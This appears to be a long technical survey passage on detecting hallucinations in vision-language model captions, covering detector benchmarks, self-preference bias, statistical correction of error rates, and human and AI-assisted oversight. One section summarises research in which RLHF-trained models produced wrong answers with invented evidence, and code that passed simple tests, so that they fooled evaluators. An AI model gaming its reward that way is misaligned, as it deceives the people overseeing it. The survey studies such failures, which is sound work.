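A model's labels can extend a small human-labelled sample only if the model finds a good share of the errors. The most direct way to get such labels is to show a VLM the image and the text and ask whether the text is correct. But its accuracy varies so much with the source of the text that a detector can do well on one captioner's output and be nearly useless on another's.

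### Asking for a score

HalDec-Bench, the test set that Saito and colleagues published in March 2026, shows how to set up such a detector. The VLM receives an image and one sentence from its caption, with instructions to judge whether the caption describes the image correctly and give a score from 0 to 100, followed by the reason. A score is more useful than a yes or no because a team can review the lowest-scoring sentences first and choose a cutoff later. Some models rarely give scores in the middle of the range, though. Llama-4's scores on GPT-4o's captions bunched near 0 and 100, which leaves few useful cutoffs.

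The researchers also tried several changes to the prompt:

- Asking for two or three sentences of reasoning before the score raised Llama-4's AUROC by 2 to 4 points on five of six captioners. GPT-4.1-mini gained on four captioners and lost more than 2 points on the other two.
- Having Llama-4 reason ten times and averaging the scores added another 2 to 4 points. Five repetitions gave most of that gain at half the price.
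- Including the caption's earlier sentences did not clearly help, even though a sentence such as "It is red" makes little sense alone.

Splitting a text into single claims, which made RLAIF-V's labels more reliable, also helps detectors. On image descriptions, the *OmniHallu* system had a macro-F1 of 83.0% with splitting and 75.0% without it. Macro-F1 here is the average of F1 on hallucinated claims and F1 on supported ones.

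### Stronger captioners leave harder errors

HalDec-Bench has 104,000 labelled sentences, 16,800 of which contain an error. About 93,000 come from captions by ten VLMs. The rest are prompts for five image generators, paired with the resulting images. The labels passed the weighted vote, the review and the audit, which found 97% correct. The table shows the AUROC (in percent) of five detectors on captions from five of the VLMs.

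| Detector | ShareGPT's captions | Llama-4's | GPT-4o's | GPT-5's | Gemini 3 Pro's |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 75.8 | 63.9 | 58.2 | 55.9 | 58.9 |
| Llama-4 (400B) | 81.1 | 64.7 | 71.9 | 65.1 | 53.0 |
| GPT-5-mini | 81.5 | 73.0 | 69.7 | 64.1 | 55.1 |
| GPT-5 | 85.4 | 78.4 | 72.3 | 69.8 | 60.4 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 85.2 | 83.0 | 80.7 | 75.8 | 54.2 |
| *Sentences with an error* | 26.6% | 14.8% | 8.2% | 6.5% | 7.6% |

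GPT-5 separated ShareGPT's wrong sentences from its right ones fairly well, with an AUROC of 85%. It reached only 70% on its own captions and 60% on Gemini 3 Pro's. Gemini 3 Pro was the best detector on average, but it scored 54% on its own captions, barely above guessing. A strong captioner gets the obvious things right, so its remaining errors are small details that another model is also likely to miss. Image generators show the same pattern. GPT-5's AUROC was 85% on pictures from Stable Diffusion 3.5 and between 67 and 72% on pictures from the four other generators.

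The last two columns are based on only about 145 errors from GPT-5 and 190 from Gemini 3 Pro, so differences of two or three points between detectors mean little there. Labelling mistakes also distort AUROC more when errors are rare. If annotators wrongly marked 1.5% of all sentences as errors, these mistakes would make up 6% of the sentences marked as errors in ShareGPT's captions but 23% in GPT-5's. A detector with a true AUROC of 85% on both would then appear to have 83% on ShareGPT's captions and 77% on GPT-5's. Saito and colleagues reviewed most proposed errors themselves, so such mistakes are probably rarer than this, and even at 1.5% they would explain only part of the drop.

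A detector's scores on older test sets can greatly overstate how well it finds errors in a newer model's captions. GPT-5-mini had an AUROC of 95% on FOIL, where a program planted the errors, and 85% on M-HalDetect, which uses InstructBLIP descriptions from 2023, but only 70% on GPT-4o's captions.

Cheaper alternatives did even worse. TripletCLIP, a small model trained to match images with text, averaged 52%. On GPT-4o's captions, the tool pipeline UniHD scored 63%, while the smaller Llama-4 (109B) scored 68% with only a prompt.

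### Does a model overlook its own errors?

No detector did well on Gemini 3 Pro's captions. The best, an open Qwen3 model, reached 62%, and Gemini 3 Pro itself reached 54%. Its low score is therefore not clear evidence of self-preference, the tendency of a model to rate its own output too highly.

Comparing Gemini 3 Pro with GPT-5 helps separate self-preference from caption difficulty. The two were within two points of each other on captions by ShareGPT, LLaVA-NeXT, Qwen2 and CogVLM. Gemini 3 Pro was ahead by 5 points on the harder captions by Llama-4, 8 on GPT-4o's and 6 on GPT-5's, but it was 6 points behind on its own. Something specific to its own text therefore made Gemini 3 Pro a worse detector. The evidence of self-preference in GPT-5 is weaker, because Gemini 3 Pro's lead on GPT-5's captions was between its leads on Llama-4's and GPT-4o's.

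A likely cause is that a captioner writes word sequences to which it assigns a high probability. *MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias* (2026) points out that these sequences still have a high probability when the same model judges them. In one of its examples, Gemini 2.5 Pro gave its own captions an average score of 0.80, while GPT-4o gave them 0.69. That could mean that Gemini 2.5 Pro gives high scores to all captions, so the AUROC comparison above is better evidence. Saito and colleagues also found that Llama-4 assigned a higher probability to hallucinated sentences than to correct ones, even when they were paired with a randomly chosen image. The hallucinated sentences were more plausible as text, as one would expect if they came from the captioner's prior.

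Reasoning before judging does not remove the bias, at least in text-only tests. *Beyond the Surface* (2025) compared an ordinary Qwen model with two reasoning models built on the same base, and both reasoning models still rated their own answers higher than the reference judgements supported. A team can use a different developer's model as the detector, but that model can also favour or disfavour the captioner's text. The only way to be sure it doesn't is to compare its judgements with human labels of that captioner's output.

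### First sentences, counts and directions

Detectors in HalDec-Bench gave higher scores to sentences from the beginning of a caption, whether or not the sentences were correct. The prompt did not include each sentence's position. Saito and colleagues suggest that first sentences tend to be generic overviews, such as "The image shows a street scene", and that sentences like that are common in VLMs' training data.

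Captioners do make fewer errors in the first sentence. Errors were most common in the second to fourth sentences and became rarer again after the sixth, where captions often end with a general remark. A high score for a first sentence is therefore reasonable on average. But an error there usually concerns the main subject of the picture, and the detector is more likely to miss it than an error in a later sentence.

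Detectors also gave high scores to sentences with a wrong count or direction, such as a caption that says a person is facing left when they are facing right in the photograph. In the earlier surfboard caption, a VLM would probably judge the colour more accurately than the number of gulls or the direction they are flying.

Locating the wrong words within a sentence is harder than detecting that the sentence is wrong. Saito and colleagues told four models that a sentence contained an error and asked them to mark it. Only 24% of the marks from the best model, Llama-4 (400B), matched the annotators', even though an IoU of 0.3 counted as a match. GPT-4o mini did better at this than Qwen2.5 (32B), so a team that needs the wrong words marked should test models on that task.

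### Averaging detectors and filtering captions

Averaging the scores of two detectors helps when they make different mistakes. The average of GPT-5-mini and Llama-4 (109B) had an AUROC of 86% on ShareGPT's captions, 4.5 points above the better of the two and about as good as GPT-5. On GPT-4o's captions the gain was 4.2 points. On Llama-4's own captions, averaging lowered the result by 0.7 points because one of the detectors was weak there. On Gemini 3 Pro's captions the average reached only 58%, and averaging can't recover errors that both models miss.

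A detector can be less accurate when it is used to filter training data, as OVFact's results suggested. Saito and colleagues kept the 20% of GPT-4o's sentences that Llama-4 scored highest, and the error rate fell from 8.2% to 5.0%. This is a useful improvement if captions are cheap to generate, but discarding four-fifths of the text still left the error rate at about three-fifths of its original level.

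The researchers also tested whether such filtering improves a trained model. They fine-tuned CLIP, a model that matches images with captions, on about one million captions selected from five million written by Qwen2. CLIP ranked the right COCO image among its top five results for 56.3% of test captions when the training captions were chosen at random, and for 58.6% when they were ones Qwen3-VL had scored highly. Results improved on three of four such tests and got slightly worse on the fourth.

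### A contest to mark the wrong words

SHROOM-Visions, a contest that ended in summer 2026, tested detectors on the spans in SHEEP. Vázquez and colleagues organised it and received 623 submissions from 27 teams. A detector had to give the probability that each character of an answer belonged to a hallucination, along with the type of error.

The best average IoU over the four languages was 0.51. *Vroom-Vroom at SHROOM-Visions* led in French, Italian and Chinese, with IoUs between 0.48 and 0.53, and TÜRKSAT led in English with 0.48. Both used fine-tuned VLMs, and the organisers had supplied about 15,200 labelled answers for training, so the best results still drew on a large amount of human labelling.

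Part of that 0.51 is credit for predicting nothing. An answer scores 1, the maximum, if neither the annotators nor the detector marked anything in it. Annotators left between 15.5 and 25.5% of the test answers unmarked, depending on the language, so a program that never marks anything would have an IoU of 0.16 to 0.26. In the language with the most unmarked answers, half of a detector's 0.51 could come from those answers, and its average on the rest would then be only 0.34. One participant, Srinivas Harish, submitted a paper on this problem, "Half of a span-level hallucination score is credit for predicting nothing".

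The detectors marked no errors in 31 to 46% of answers, a far higher share than the annotators left unmarked, so they must have missed errors in many of those answers. Vázquez and colleagues suggest adding a separate measure for unmarked answers. A team running its own test can report the IoU for answers its annotators marked and the false-alarm rate for answers they left unmarked.

The contest score of 0.51 and the mean IoU of 0.42 between SHEEP's annotators measure different things, so we can't conclude from them that software now marks errors more consistently than people. The 0.42 measures how well individual annotators agree with each other on the preselected sample. The 0.51 measures how well a detector matches every character that any of three annotators marked, on all three samples, and includes the credit for blanks. A fair comparison would hold back one annotator's marks, then use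 the contest's rule to score both those marks and the detector's against the other two annotators' marks.

The order of the teams is uncertain too. The organisers drew 25,000 random resamples of the test answers and ranked the teams on each. TÜRKSAT, first in English, had an average rank of 2.9 and placed between 1st and 10th in the middle 95% of resamples. Vroom-Vroom placed between 1st and 7th in Chinese. With about 1,200 test answers per language, a lead of a point or two is almost no evidence that one detector is better than another.

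### Why ranking models is easier than catching errors

*HaloQuest* (Wang, Bingham and colleagues, 2024) reports much more favourable results. Gemini marked the answers of 16 VLMs to questions designed to cause hallucinations, and the accuracy it assigned to each model had a correlation of 0.99 with human raters' scores. It agreed with the raters on 95.3% of individual answers, compared with 93.4% when given a plain text prompt. The improvement came from making Gemini write out the main point of each answer before comparing them.

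Gemini had an easier task than the detectors in HalDec-Bench because it compared each answer with reference answers and did not have to work out what the image showed. The 95.3% agreement is also less impressive than it sounds. The 13 open models were right only 17% of the time on average, so a program that marked all their answers wrong would have agreed with the raters 83% of the time.

The correlation of 0.99 is high largely because the models' accuracy varied so widely, from 7 to 76%. Differences between good models were less reliable. The raters put Gemini 1.5 Pro 8 points ahead of GPT-4o, while the Gemini scorer put it 15 points ahead. The larger gap is consistent with self-preference, but one pair of models isn't enough to establish it.

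Averages can also hide mistakes on single items. Suppose captioner A makes an error in 10% of sentences and captioner B in 20%. A detector catches 60% of the errors and wrongly flags 5% of the correct sentences. It flags 10.5% of A's sentences and 16% of B's, so with 1,000 sentences from each, it will almost always rank A as more accurate. But it misses 40% of the errors, and 43% of its flags on A's sentences are false alarms. This detector would be good enough for a developer choosing between A and B, but not for a blind user who wants to know whether a medicine label was read correctly.

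Ranking becomes unreliable when the detector is more accurate on some captioners than others. Suppose the detector also writes captions, makes an error in 20% of sentences and catches only 20% of its own errors. It would flag 8% of its own sentences and so rank itself above A, despite making twice as many errors. HalDec-Bench suggests that this is a real risk with current models, both because they favor their own captions and because better captioners make errors that are harder to catch.

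*Unified Hallucination Fuzzing for Multimodal Large Language Models* reports a less favourable result on single answers. Its best automatic measure, a GPT model that grades severity from 0 to 10, agreed with people on 80% of answers (kappa 0.55). The model was also given reference answers and examples of wrong answers.

### Video, audio and the newest models

*OmniHallu* extends the test to video and audio. Three models vote on each claim (an object detector handles claims about objects in images), and GPT-5.2 makes the final decision from their evidence. The table compares this system's macro-F1 with that of the best single model checking the text on its own.

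| Input | Single model | Full system |
|---|---|---|
| Image | 76.9% (GPT-4.1) | 83.0% |
| Video | 70.1% (Qwen2.5-VL-72B) | 77.1% |
| Audio | 66.3% (Qwen2-Audio-7B) | 74.1% |

Much of the gain comes from the stronger final model. When GPT-4.1 made the final decision instead of GPT-5.2, the system scored 78.4% on images, slightly below the 78.9% that GPT-4.1 scored with UniHD's tools. Audio was the hardest kind of input, probably in part because the available audio models are much smaller than the image models. For all kinds of input, invented objects were the easiest to detect and wrong relations were the hardest.

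These scores are also higher than a team should expect in practice. The researchers dropped the 24% of samples on which three annotators did not fully agree, which removed the most doubtful cases. Hallucinations were also common in the test. The system caught 81% of hallucinated claims about images and wrongly flagged 17% of supported ones. At those rates, if only 5% of claims were hallucinated, about one flag in five would be right.

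Vision-language models are cheap enough to use as detectors. The full system costs about \$0.12 per sample, or \$0.05 if a small trained model handles the easy claims, and asking GPT-4.1 one question costs \$0.02. By comparison, SHEEP's three human labels per item cost an estimated €1.50.

*HalluWord* (Shi, Fu and colleagues, 2026) tested newer detectors, including GPT-6.1 Sol and Gemini 3.8 Flash. The detectors had to mark each wrong word in the answers that six small open VLMs gave to 1,500 questions about images. The table gives word-level F1 in percent. The last column is for a model whose labelled answers none of the trained detectors had seen.

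| Detector | Average for five VLMs | Qwen3.5-4B |
|---|---|---|
| Word probability | 25.8 | 22.8 |
| Probe trained on each VLM's labelled answers | 57.8 | not tested |
| Qwen3.8-27B, prompted | 57.6 | 52.4 |
| Qwen3.8-27B, trained on labelled answers | 70.1 | 64.5 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash, prompted | 69.4 | 63.9 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol, prompted | 70.5 | 65.8 |

Prompting a leading vision-language model now detects hallucinations better than a probe trained on the captioner's internal signals and labeled outputs. Labels still have some value, since they raised an open model's score by more than 12 points, to the level of the commercial models.

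GPT-6.1 Sol's score is problematic because the model helped to make the labels. It and Claude Opus 5 independently labelled every answer with a reference answer in front of them. Shi and colleagues kept the labels for the 83% of answers on which the two models agreed exactly, and people reviewed most of the rest. If both models missed an error, the label is wrong, and GPT-6.1 Sol is scored as correct when it misses the error again. People also audited 300 answers, but only ones in which both models had marked something, so the audit could not find errors in answers that both had left unmarked. Even with this advantage, GPT-6.1 Sol reached only about 70%. The main difference from the labelling stage was that it no longer had the reference answer. Giving the reference answer to the trained Qwen detector raised its F1 from 70.1% to 74.2%.

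HalluWord and HalDec-Bench are probably compatible on counting, though their results seem to conflict. In HalluWord, every method scored highest on questions about counting and questions about text in the image, and the trained Qwen detector reached 80% on both. Its lowest scores, 59% and 60%, were on size and shape. A question about how many dogs there are makes clear what to count and which word of the answer could be wrong, whereas in a long caption the number is one of many details. HalluWord's answers also came from small models, and a much stronger model can often correct their miscounts.

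That last point limits what HalluWord can show about the newest models. GPT-6.1 Sol had an F1 of 79% on answers by LLaVA-1.5-7B, a 2023 model, and 63% on those by GLM-4.6V-Flash. Wrong words are rarer in the second set, which by itself lowers F1, but the difference is in the same direction as in HalDec-Bench. Detection is easier when a strong model checks a weak captioner, but most developers need to check a captioner that is about as good as any model they could use as a detector.

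### Correcting an error rate with 500 human labels

A detector that is too unreliable to catch single errors can still help to measure an error rate. The earlier correction of a model's estimate with 1,000 human labels is an example of prediction-powered inference, which Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced in 2023. *Statistically Reliable LLM-Based Ranking Evaluation via Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) recommends this approach over trying to build better judges, as most earlier work did. As a formula, the estimated error rate is

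$$\hat\theta = \hat p + (h - d)$$

where $\hat p$ is the share of the large set that the detector flags, $h$ is the share of the small sample that people find wrong, and $d$ is the share of the same small sample that the detector flags. The term in brackets is the detector's measured bias, with the sign reversed.

Suppose a captioner makes an error in 8% of its outputs, and a team has 500 human labels and 10,000 unlabelled outputs. The precision of the team's error-rate estimate depends on how often the detector and the annotators disagree.

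*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) gives the variance of the estimate, which in slightly simpler notation is

$$\frac{p(1-p)}{n} + \frac{D - (\theta - p)^2}{m}$$

Here $\theta$ is the true error rate, $p$ is the share of outputs that the detector flags in the long run, and $D$ is the share on which it disagrees with people. The large set has $n$ outputs and the human-labelled set has $m$. The square root of the variance is the standard error, the typical distance between the estimate and $\theta$. The table compares two detectors that both flag 7% of outputs.

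| Method | Standard error |
|---|---|
| 500 human labels alone | 1.2 points |
| With a detector that disagrees with people on 3% of outputs | 0.8 points |
| With a detector that disagrees on 9% | 1.4 points |
| With the same detector at a weight of 0.36 | 1.1 points |

The first detector catches three of every four errors and wrongly flags one output in 100. Without the detector, people would have to label about 1,100 outputs to reach the same precision, so it saves 600 labels, or €900 at €1.50 each.

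The second detector catches three of every eight errors and wrongly flags four of every 100 outputs. Using it makes the estimate worse than ignoring it, even though it agrees with people on 91% of outputs. A program that never flagged anything would agree with them on 92%.

The remedy is to give the detector less weight. The estimate becomes $h + \lambda(\hat p - d)$, and the team chooses $\lambda$ between 0, which ignores the detector, and 1, which gives the original formula. PPI++, a 2024 refinement, calculates $\lambda$ from the data. With the best $\lambda$ and a reasonably large sample, even a poor detector does not make the estimate less precise, though here it reduces the standard error by less than a tenth. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) reaches a similar result for a different correction, which improves on human labels alone only for some combinations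 of judge accuracy and true rate.

At full weight, the detector helps in this example only if it disagrees with people on less than about 7% of outputs. If the captioner improves until 1% of its outputs are wrong, that limit drops to just under 1%, so a detector of a given quality can contribute less as the captioner gets better. For comparison, HaloQuest's scorer disagreed with people on 4.7% of answers, even though it had reference answers.

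The correction is valid only if the 500 outputs are drawn at random from the same kind of outputs as the 10,000, so a team can't reuse a correction measured on last year's model.

Five hundred labels also give little evidence of whether the detector can be relied on to catch individual errors. At an error rate of 8%, the sample contains about 40 errors. If the detector catches 24 of them, its measured recall is 60%, but the true figure could easily be anywhere from 45 to 75%. To estimate recall to within five points, a team needs about 370 errors, which means labelling 4,600 outputs at a cost of about €6,900. At an error rate of 1%, it would take 37,000 outputs and €55,000.

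## Errors that human checkers miss

These estimates all treat the human labels as correct. Extra labels can fix one annotator's slip, but not an error that most annotators miss. In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) measured how much extra labels help in a text-only task. Crowd workers searched the web to check sentences written by Google's Gemini model, and individually they were right 75.1% of the time. If their mistakes had been independent, a majority vote of five would have been right about 90% of the time. The actual majority votes, which averaged 5.5 ratings per sentence, were right only 80.6% of the time because workers tended to misjudge the same sentences.

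### Subtle errors and fading attention

Some errors are in plain view but easy to overlook. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) treats checking as signal detection, in which people gather evidence until it seems strong enough to act on. In the standard mathematical model, each sentence gives the checker an impression of how wrong it looks. These impressions vary around 0 for correct sentences and around $d'$ for hallucinated ones, both with a standard deviation of 1, so a small $d'$ means a subtle error. The checker flags a sentence when the impression exceeds a cutoff $c$. If a share $p$ of sentences are wrong, and missing an error is $k$ times as bad as raising a false alarm, the best cutoff is

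$$c = \frac{d'}{2} + \frac{1}{d'}\ln\frac{1-p}{kp}$$

The cutoff rises as errors become rarer. With $d' = 2$ and $k = 1$, a checker would catch 69% of errors when 26.5% of sentences are wrong, roughly the rate in ShareGPT's captions. The same checker, seeing equally well, would catch only 37% when 6.5% are wrong, as with a much stronger captioner. Instructions or bonuses that make a miss five times as bad as a false alarm would raise the 37% to 68%, but the checker would then flag 6% of correct sentences instead of 1%. If the stronger captioner's errors are also subtler, with a $d'$ of 1, the checker would catch only 29% even with this weighting, because money can change a checker's cutoff but doesn't make subtle errors easier to see.

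People's attention also fades, making them less likely to detect a signal as signals become rarer and the watch gets longer, according to human-factors research summarised in *Explanatory Engagement Under Rare Anomalous Failure* (2026). *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) adds that people who rarely need to correct a system gradually lose the ability to do so.

Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, gave 36 people six programming tasks each and an AI agent that wrote the code. In two of the tasks, the code passed the supplied checks but broke one of the written requirements. Participants knew that the checks covered only basic functions, yet they fixed just 28 of 71 such defects. In 34 of the 43 failures (79%), they rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5. Skill helped, but even the advanced programmers missed 43%.

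Participants were about as confident when they missed a defect as when they fixed it. But they spent an average of 10.8 minutes on the tasks where they fixed the defect and 5.8 on the others, and they rated their checking as more thorough when they fixed it. A team could therefore learn more by asking annotators how thoroughly they checked an item than by asking how sure they are.

A visible failure made people more alert, but not for long. Participants fixed 12 of 24 hidden defects that came straight after a task with an obvious failure, and 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between, though eleven cases are very few. The evidence that feedback helps is stronger. After participants saw their results from the first three tasks, the share of hidden defects they fixed rose from 28% to 51%, although practice could explain part of the rise. If caption checking works the same way, annotators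 should hear about their misses while they are still working rather than at the end of the project.

### Errors that take training to see

Ten annotators without medical training can all examine an endoscopy image closely and still miss the same wrong diagnosis. Specialists can recognise more errors, but they also miss some. For *RadMatch* (2026), researchers planted errors in radiology reports and had two radiologists read each report without knowing how many errors to expect. In reports with five to seven planted errors, the radiologists logged an average of 4.2. They must have missed at least 16% of the planted errors, and about 30% if the reports had six on average. They raised few false alarms, logging only three errors in 32 readings of reports with no planted errors. They also judged 71% of the hallucinations they logged to be clinically insignificant, so they may have passed over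 others as harmless.

When specialists check AI output for errors, their error rate needs a comparison with human work. Otherwise, readers might blame the AI for every error reported. In *A Multimodal AI Assistant for Longitudinal Chest X-Ray Reporting* (2025), three radiologists rated each report on a set of chest X-rays. They found wrong sentences in 12.3% of the AI's reports and in 11.0% of the reports that other radiologists had written. Either the human reports contained nearly as many errors or the raters objected to many readings that another radiologist would accept.

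Two checkers can agree closely and still miss the same errors. In *MRI2Rep* (2026), a junior and a senior radiologist looked at liver scans and judged 100 reports without knowing which 40 came from an AI. The junior radiologist accepted 75% of the AI's reports and the senior accepted 70%, and their agreement (kappa) across all 100 reports was 0.97. This shows that they applied the same standard, but their agreement would be just as high if both had overlooked the same small lesion.

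*PRISMM-Bench* (2025) collects mismatches between the figures and text of scientific papers from peer reviewers' comments. It includes only mismatches that reviewers noticed, so it can't show how many they missed. Its user study suggests that people use the figures more than models do. People scored 69.0% and the best model 53.5% on a measure of how much answers depended on the visual material rather than on clues in the wording.

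### Errors spread over long video or many documents

Suppose a VLM describes an hour of video and an annotator checks six randomly chosen minutes. An error that shows in only one minute has a 10% chance of being in the sample. If the annotator has to compare two particular minutes to spot the error, such as a false claim that a man left with the bag he came in with, the chance that the sample includes both is below 1%. If an error shows for 20 minutes, the chance that the sample includes at least one of them is 92%.

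Models make persistent errors of this kind. In *DIQ-H*, Lin, Wan and colleagues (2025) blurred or otherwise degraded some frames of a video and asked models about it as the picture cleared. In their example, a model mistakes a red car for a blue truck in one bad frame and keeps calling it a blue truck. GPT-4o recovered from such mistakes 78.5% of the time. Spot checks would catch many of the mistakes that persisted, but not an error confined to the blurred frames.

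Text-only evidence shows how badly people do when they can't read everything. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) gave evaluators three minutes to judge an AI's answer to a question about a story of roughly 5,000 tokens. The evaluators were experienced readers and had the story in front of them, but their judgements were wrong 41 to 43% of the time; random guessing would be wrong 50% of the time. The reference answers came from people without a time limit, so paying the same evaluators for more time would probably have helped. More time becomes expensive when an error lies in a conflict between documents. A hundred documents form 4,950 pairs, and comparing them all at one minute per pair would take more than 80 hours.

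### Convincing answers that are wrong

Clear language is not a reliable sign that a report is accurate. In *Comparative evaluation of generative AI models for chest radiograph report generation*, reviewers found the language clear in 88% of reports by two VLMs, Lingshu and MedVersa, and in 78% of reports by radiologists. But 11 to 12% of the two models' reports contained a hallucination, compared with 0.1% of the radiologists'. Another model, AIRead, had clear language in 83% of its reports and hallucinations in 0.3%.

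An explanation can make a wrong answer more believable, especially to someone who can't see the image. *Believing without Seeing* (He, Srinivasan and colleagues, 2025) describes a VLM that was asked what time of day a photograph showed. It answered "noon" and cited the shadows and a clock on a building, but didn't mention the time on the clock. The correct answer was afternoon.

He and colleagues tried to warn users about a VLM's wrong answers by giving the explanation for each answer two scores. For the first, GPT-4o turns the explanation's visual details into yes-or-no questions and answers them from the image. The score is the share of "yes" answers. The second measures how strongly the explanation supports the chosen answer over the alternatives. Participants judged the VLM's answers without seeing the images. Those who saw the product of the two scores were right 11.1 percentage points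 more often than those who saw only the explanation, and believed wrong answers 15.4 points less often.

The participants responded to the numerical score more than to its meaning. When the researchers showed the same scores under a different name, the results hardly changed. A score that was high for wrong answers would probably have misled them just as easily.

### What happens when training rewards approval

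Wen and colleagues mainly asked whether RLHF makes wrong answers more convincing, and they studied only text and code. They trained one language model to answer questions about stories and another to write programs. A reward model scored the first model's answers. The second model was rewarded when its programs passed the two simplest tests, which resembled the way evaluators checked code. People then judged outputs from before and after training, with three minutes per question and ten per program. The table shows how often they accepted wrong outputs.

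| Task and source of the reward | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Questions, judgements of similar answers | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Questions, general user preferences | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programs, two simple tests | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The models' accuracy barely improved. The evaluators had not reduced their effort, since they used the full three minutes on questions and spent slightly more time on programs after training than before. The trained question-answering model invented more convincing evidence and contradicted itself less. The programs became harder to read, and wrong ones often passed every test the evaluators wrote. When the researchers rewarded correctness instead, the resulting models' wrong answers misled people far less often.

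Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, dispute that the original study used ordinary RLHF. They found that the training code had cut the stories so short that, in 86 to 88% of the examples, the model being trained didn't have enough information to answer the question. The reward model never received the stories, so it couldn't recognise a right answer.

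Chandna and colleagues reran the version with general user preferences. With full stories, a newer model and reasoning before each answer, training raised accuracy from 49% to 72%. When they shortened the stories again but kept the other changes, accuracy stayed near chance, whereas in the original setup it had fallen as the reward rose. So the shortened stories explain why the model learned so little, but the original reward hacking also depended on the older model or the way it answered. They did not repeat the human evaluation or retrain the programming model.

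In a reply published with *do language models really learn to mislead humans via rlhf*, Wen and colleagues say that cutting long inputs is common and that withholding the stories simulated the situation of people who lack time to check them. The second argument is partly convincing, because real annotators often can't check everything. But a developer would normally give the model enough information to answer, and the original paper did not mention that most examples lacked that information. The human results are good evidence that training against a judge who can't check the facts produces answers that fool people, but weak evidence of how much ordinary RLHF does so.

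A reward model for captions receives the photograph, but if it can't make out a detail, it can only reward a description of that detail for sounding right. Sun and colleagues' first attempt at RLHF had this problem.

### Scalable oversight

Scalable oversight is the attempt to supervise AI systems, usually with help from other AI systems, when people can't fully check their work on their own. Researchers at Google DeepMind call it amplified oversight, because "scalable" can also mean checking a large number of outputs.

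One way to help checkers is to have a model write a critique. A person can then read "the carton is labeled oat milk, not goat milk" and look at the carton, rather than search the whole caption for errors. Saunders and colleagues studied such critiques in 2022 and included subtle, misleading errors in their tests. Wen and colleagues say most later work on AI assistance did not include such errors. CriticGPT, a 2024 model for finding bugs in code, did better than individual people. But according to Jain and colleagues' review of earlier work, people working with CriticGPT did no better than the model alone.

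In debate, two models argue for opposite answers and a person decides between them. Debate is meant to expose false claims that the judge would have missed. According to the same review, it had helped only when the debaters had information that the judge lacked. A judge who can see the kitchen photograph may therefore gain little from a debate about the mugs. Debate seems more promising for a medical scan, where the debaters could point out features that the judge wouldn't recognise without help.

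Jain and colleagues tested a simple form of debate in their fact-checking task, with one argument for each side. It did not change people's accuracy, whether or not the AI's own verdict was right. This was not a strong test, because the model had no training in arguing both sides, and the arguments were twice as long as any other form of help, so people may have ignored them.

### Dividing the work between people and AI

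Jain and colleagues had more success when they gave people only the cases in which the AI's confidence was low. Their AI rater searched the web and judged each sentence up to 50 times. They measured its confidence as the share of judgements that agreed with the majority. People rated the 280 of the 1,918 sentences for which this share was 62% or less.

| Who rated the sentences | Accuracy on all 1,918 |
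|---|---|
| People, majority vote | 80.6% |
| AI | 87.7% |
| AI, with people rating the 280 unsure cases | 89.3% |
| The same, with people seeing the AI's evidence | 91.3% |

The researchers chose the 62% cutoff using the same sentences, so the results may be slightly too good. The last group also included people who had practised in earlier rounds.

The kind of help made a large difference. Showing people the AI's search results and selected quotations, without its reasoning or verdict, raised individual accuracy from 71.3% to 79.3% on unsure cases that the AI had got right. On those it had got wrong, accuracy did not clearly change (64.0% with the evidence and 61.5% without it). When people also saw the AI's reasoning and verdict, their accuracy rose to about 85% where the AI was right but fell below the unassisted level where it was wrong, so the gains and losses roughly cancelled out.

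For captions, the equivalent of showing evidence would be to enlarge the part of the photograph that a claim refers to and let the annotator judge the claim. This should work well for a claim about the label on a carton, but less well for a claim about an invented object, which has no region to enlarge.

Three-quarters of the remaining mistakes were in sentences that no person checked. The AI was wrong on about 236 sentences, but only about 111 of these were among the 280 that people checked. When people had evidence, their majority vote reduced those 111 mistakes to about 43. The AI was confident but wrong on the other 125 sentences, so even perfect raters could have raised the team's accuracy only to about 93.5%.

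### Testing an assistant with planted errors

A team can find out how an assistant will fail by giving captions with known errors to two groups of annotators, one with the assistant and one without.

Over-reliance means accepting the assistant's advice when it is wrong. In a small text-only study, *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025), people agreed with a wrong answer from ChatGPT in nine cases and disagreed in four. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) warns that a persuasive explanation could lead raters to defer every time, which would remove the benefit of having them. A team can measure over-reliance by planting errors that the assistant misses or defends, then comparing how often raters with and without the assistant accept them. With a hundred such errors, the team could detect a drop in accuracy of 20 percentage points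 but could miss a small one, because the estimate would be uncertain by about 14 points either way.

Measuring false alarms requires captions that careful checking has shown to be correct. The team counts how often the assistant objects to them and how often annotators then mark a true statement as wrong. A critic model that lists more possible flaws also tends to invent more of them. In *MRI2Rep*, an automatic judge based on Claude 3.5 accepted 61.8% of the AI's reports, fewer than either radiologist did. The researchers regard this strictness as an advantage, but some of the extra rejections could be false alarms, and acceptance rates alone can't separate these from errors the radiologists missed.

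Errors that both the human checker and the AI assistant miss are harder to test for. *Beyond single-channel agentic benchmarking* (2026) calculates that if a person catches 80% of hazards and an AI catches 60%, together they miss 0.2 × 0.4 = 8%. This assumes that their misses are independent. If the AI catches only a fifth of the hazards that the person misses, together they miss 0.2 × 0.8 = 16%, and the AI raises the combined catch rate by four percentage points instead of twelve. It is therefore more useful to measure the assistant's catch rate on errors that unassisted people missed than its overall catch rate.

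An assistant may also miss the same things as the captioner, particularly if both use the same vision encoder. Errors that a program inserts into the text may not reveal this, because the captioner might never have made them. A better method is for the team to edit one of the mugs out of the photograph, ask the captioner to describe the new picture and keep the cases in which it still counts the missing mug. These are the captioner's own errors, and the team knows about them without needing a person to spot them. It can then measure how many the assistant catches.

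Planted errors should also be about as rare as real ones. The signal detection formula predicts that annotators who see an error in every third caption will flag doubtful claims more readily than they would in ordinary work, so the test would overstate how well they catch errors.

### Can assisted people keep pace?

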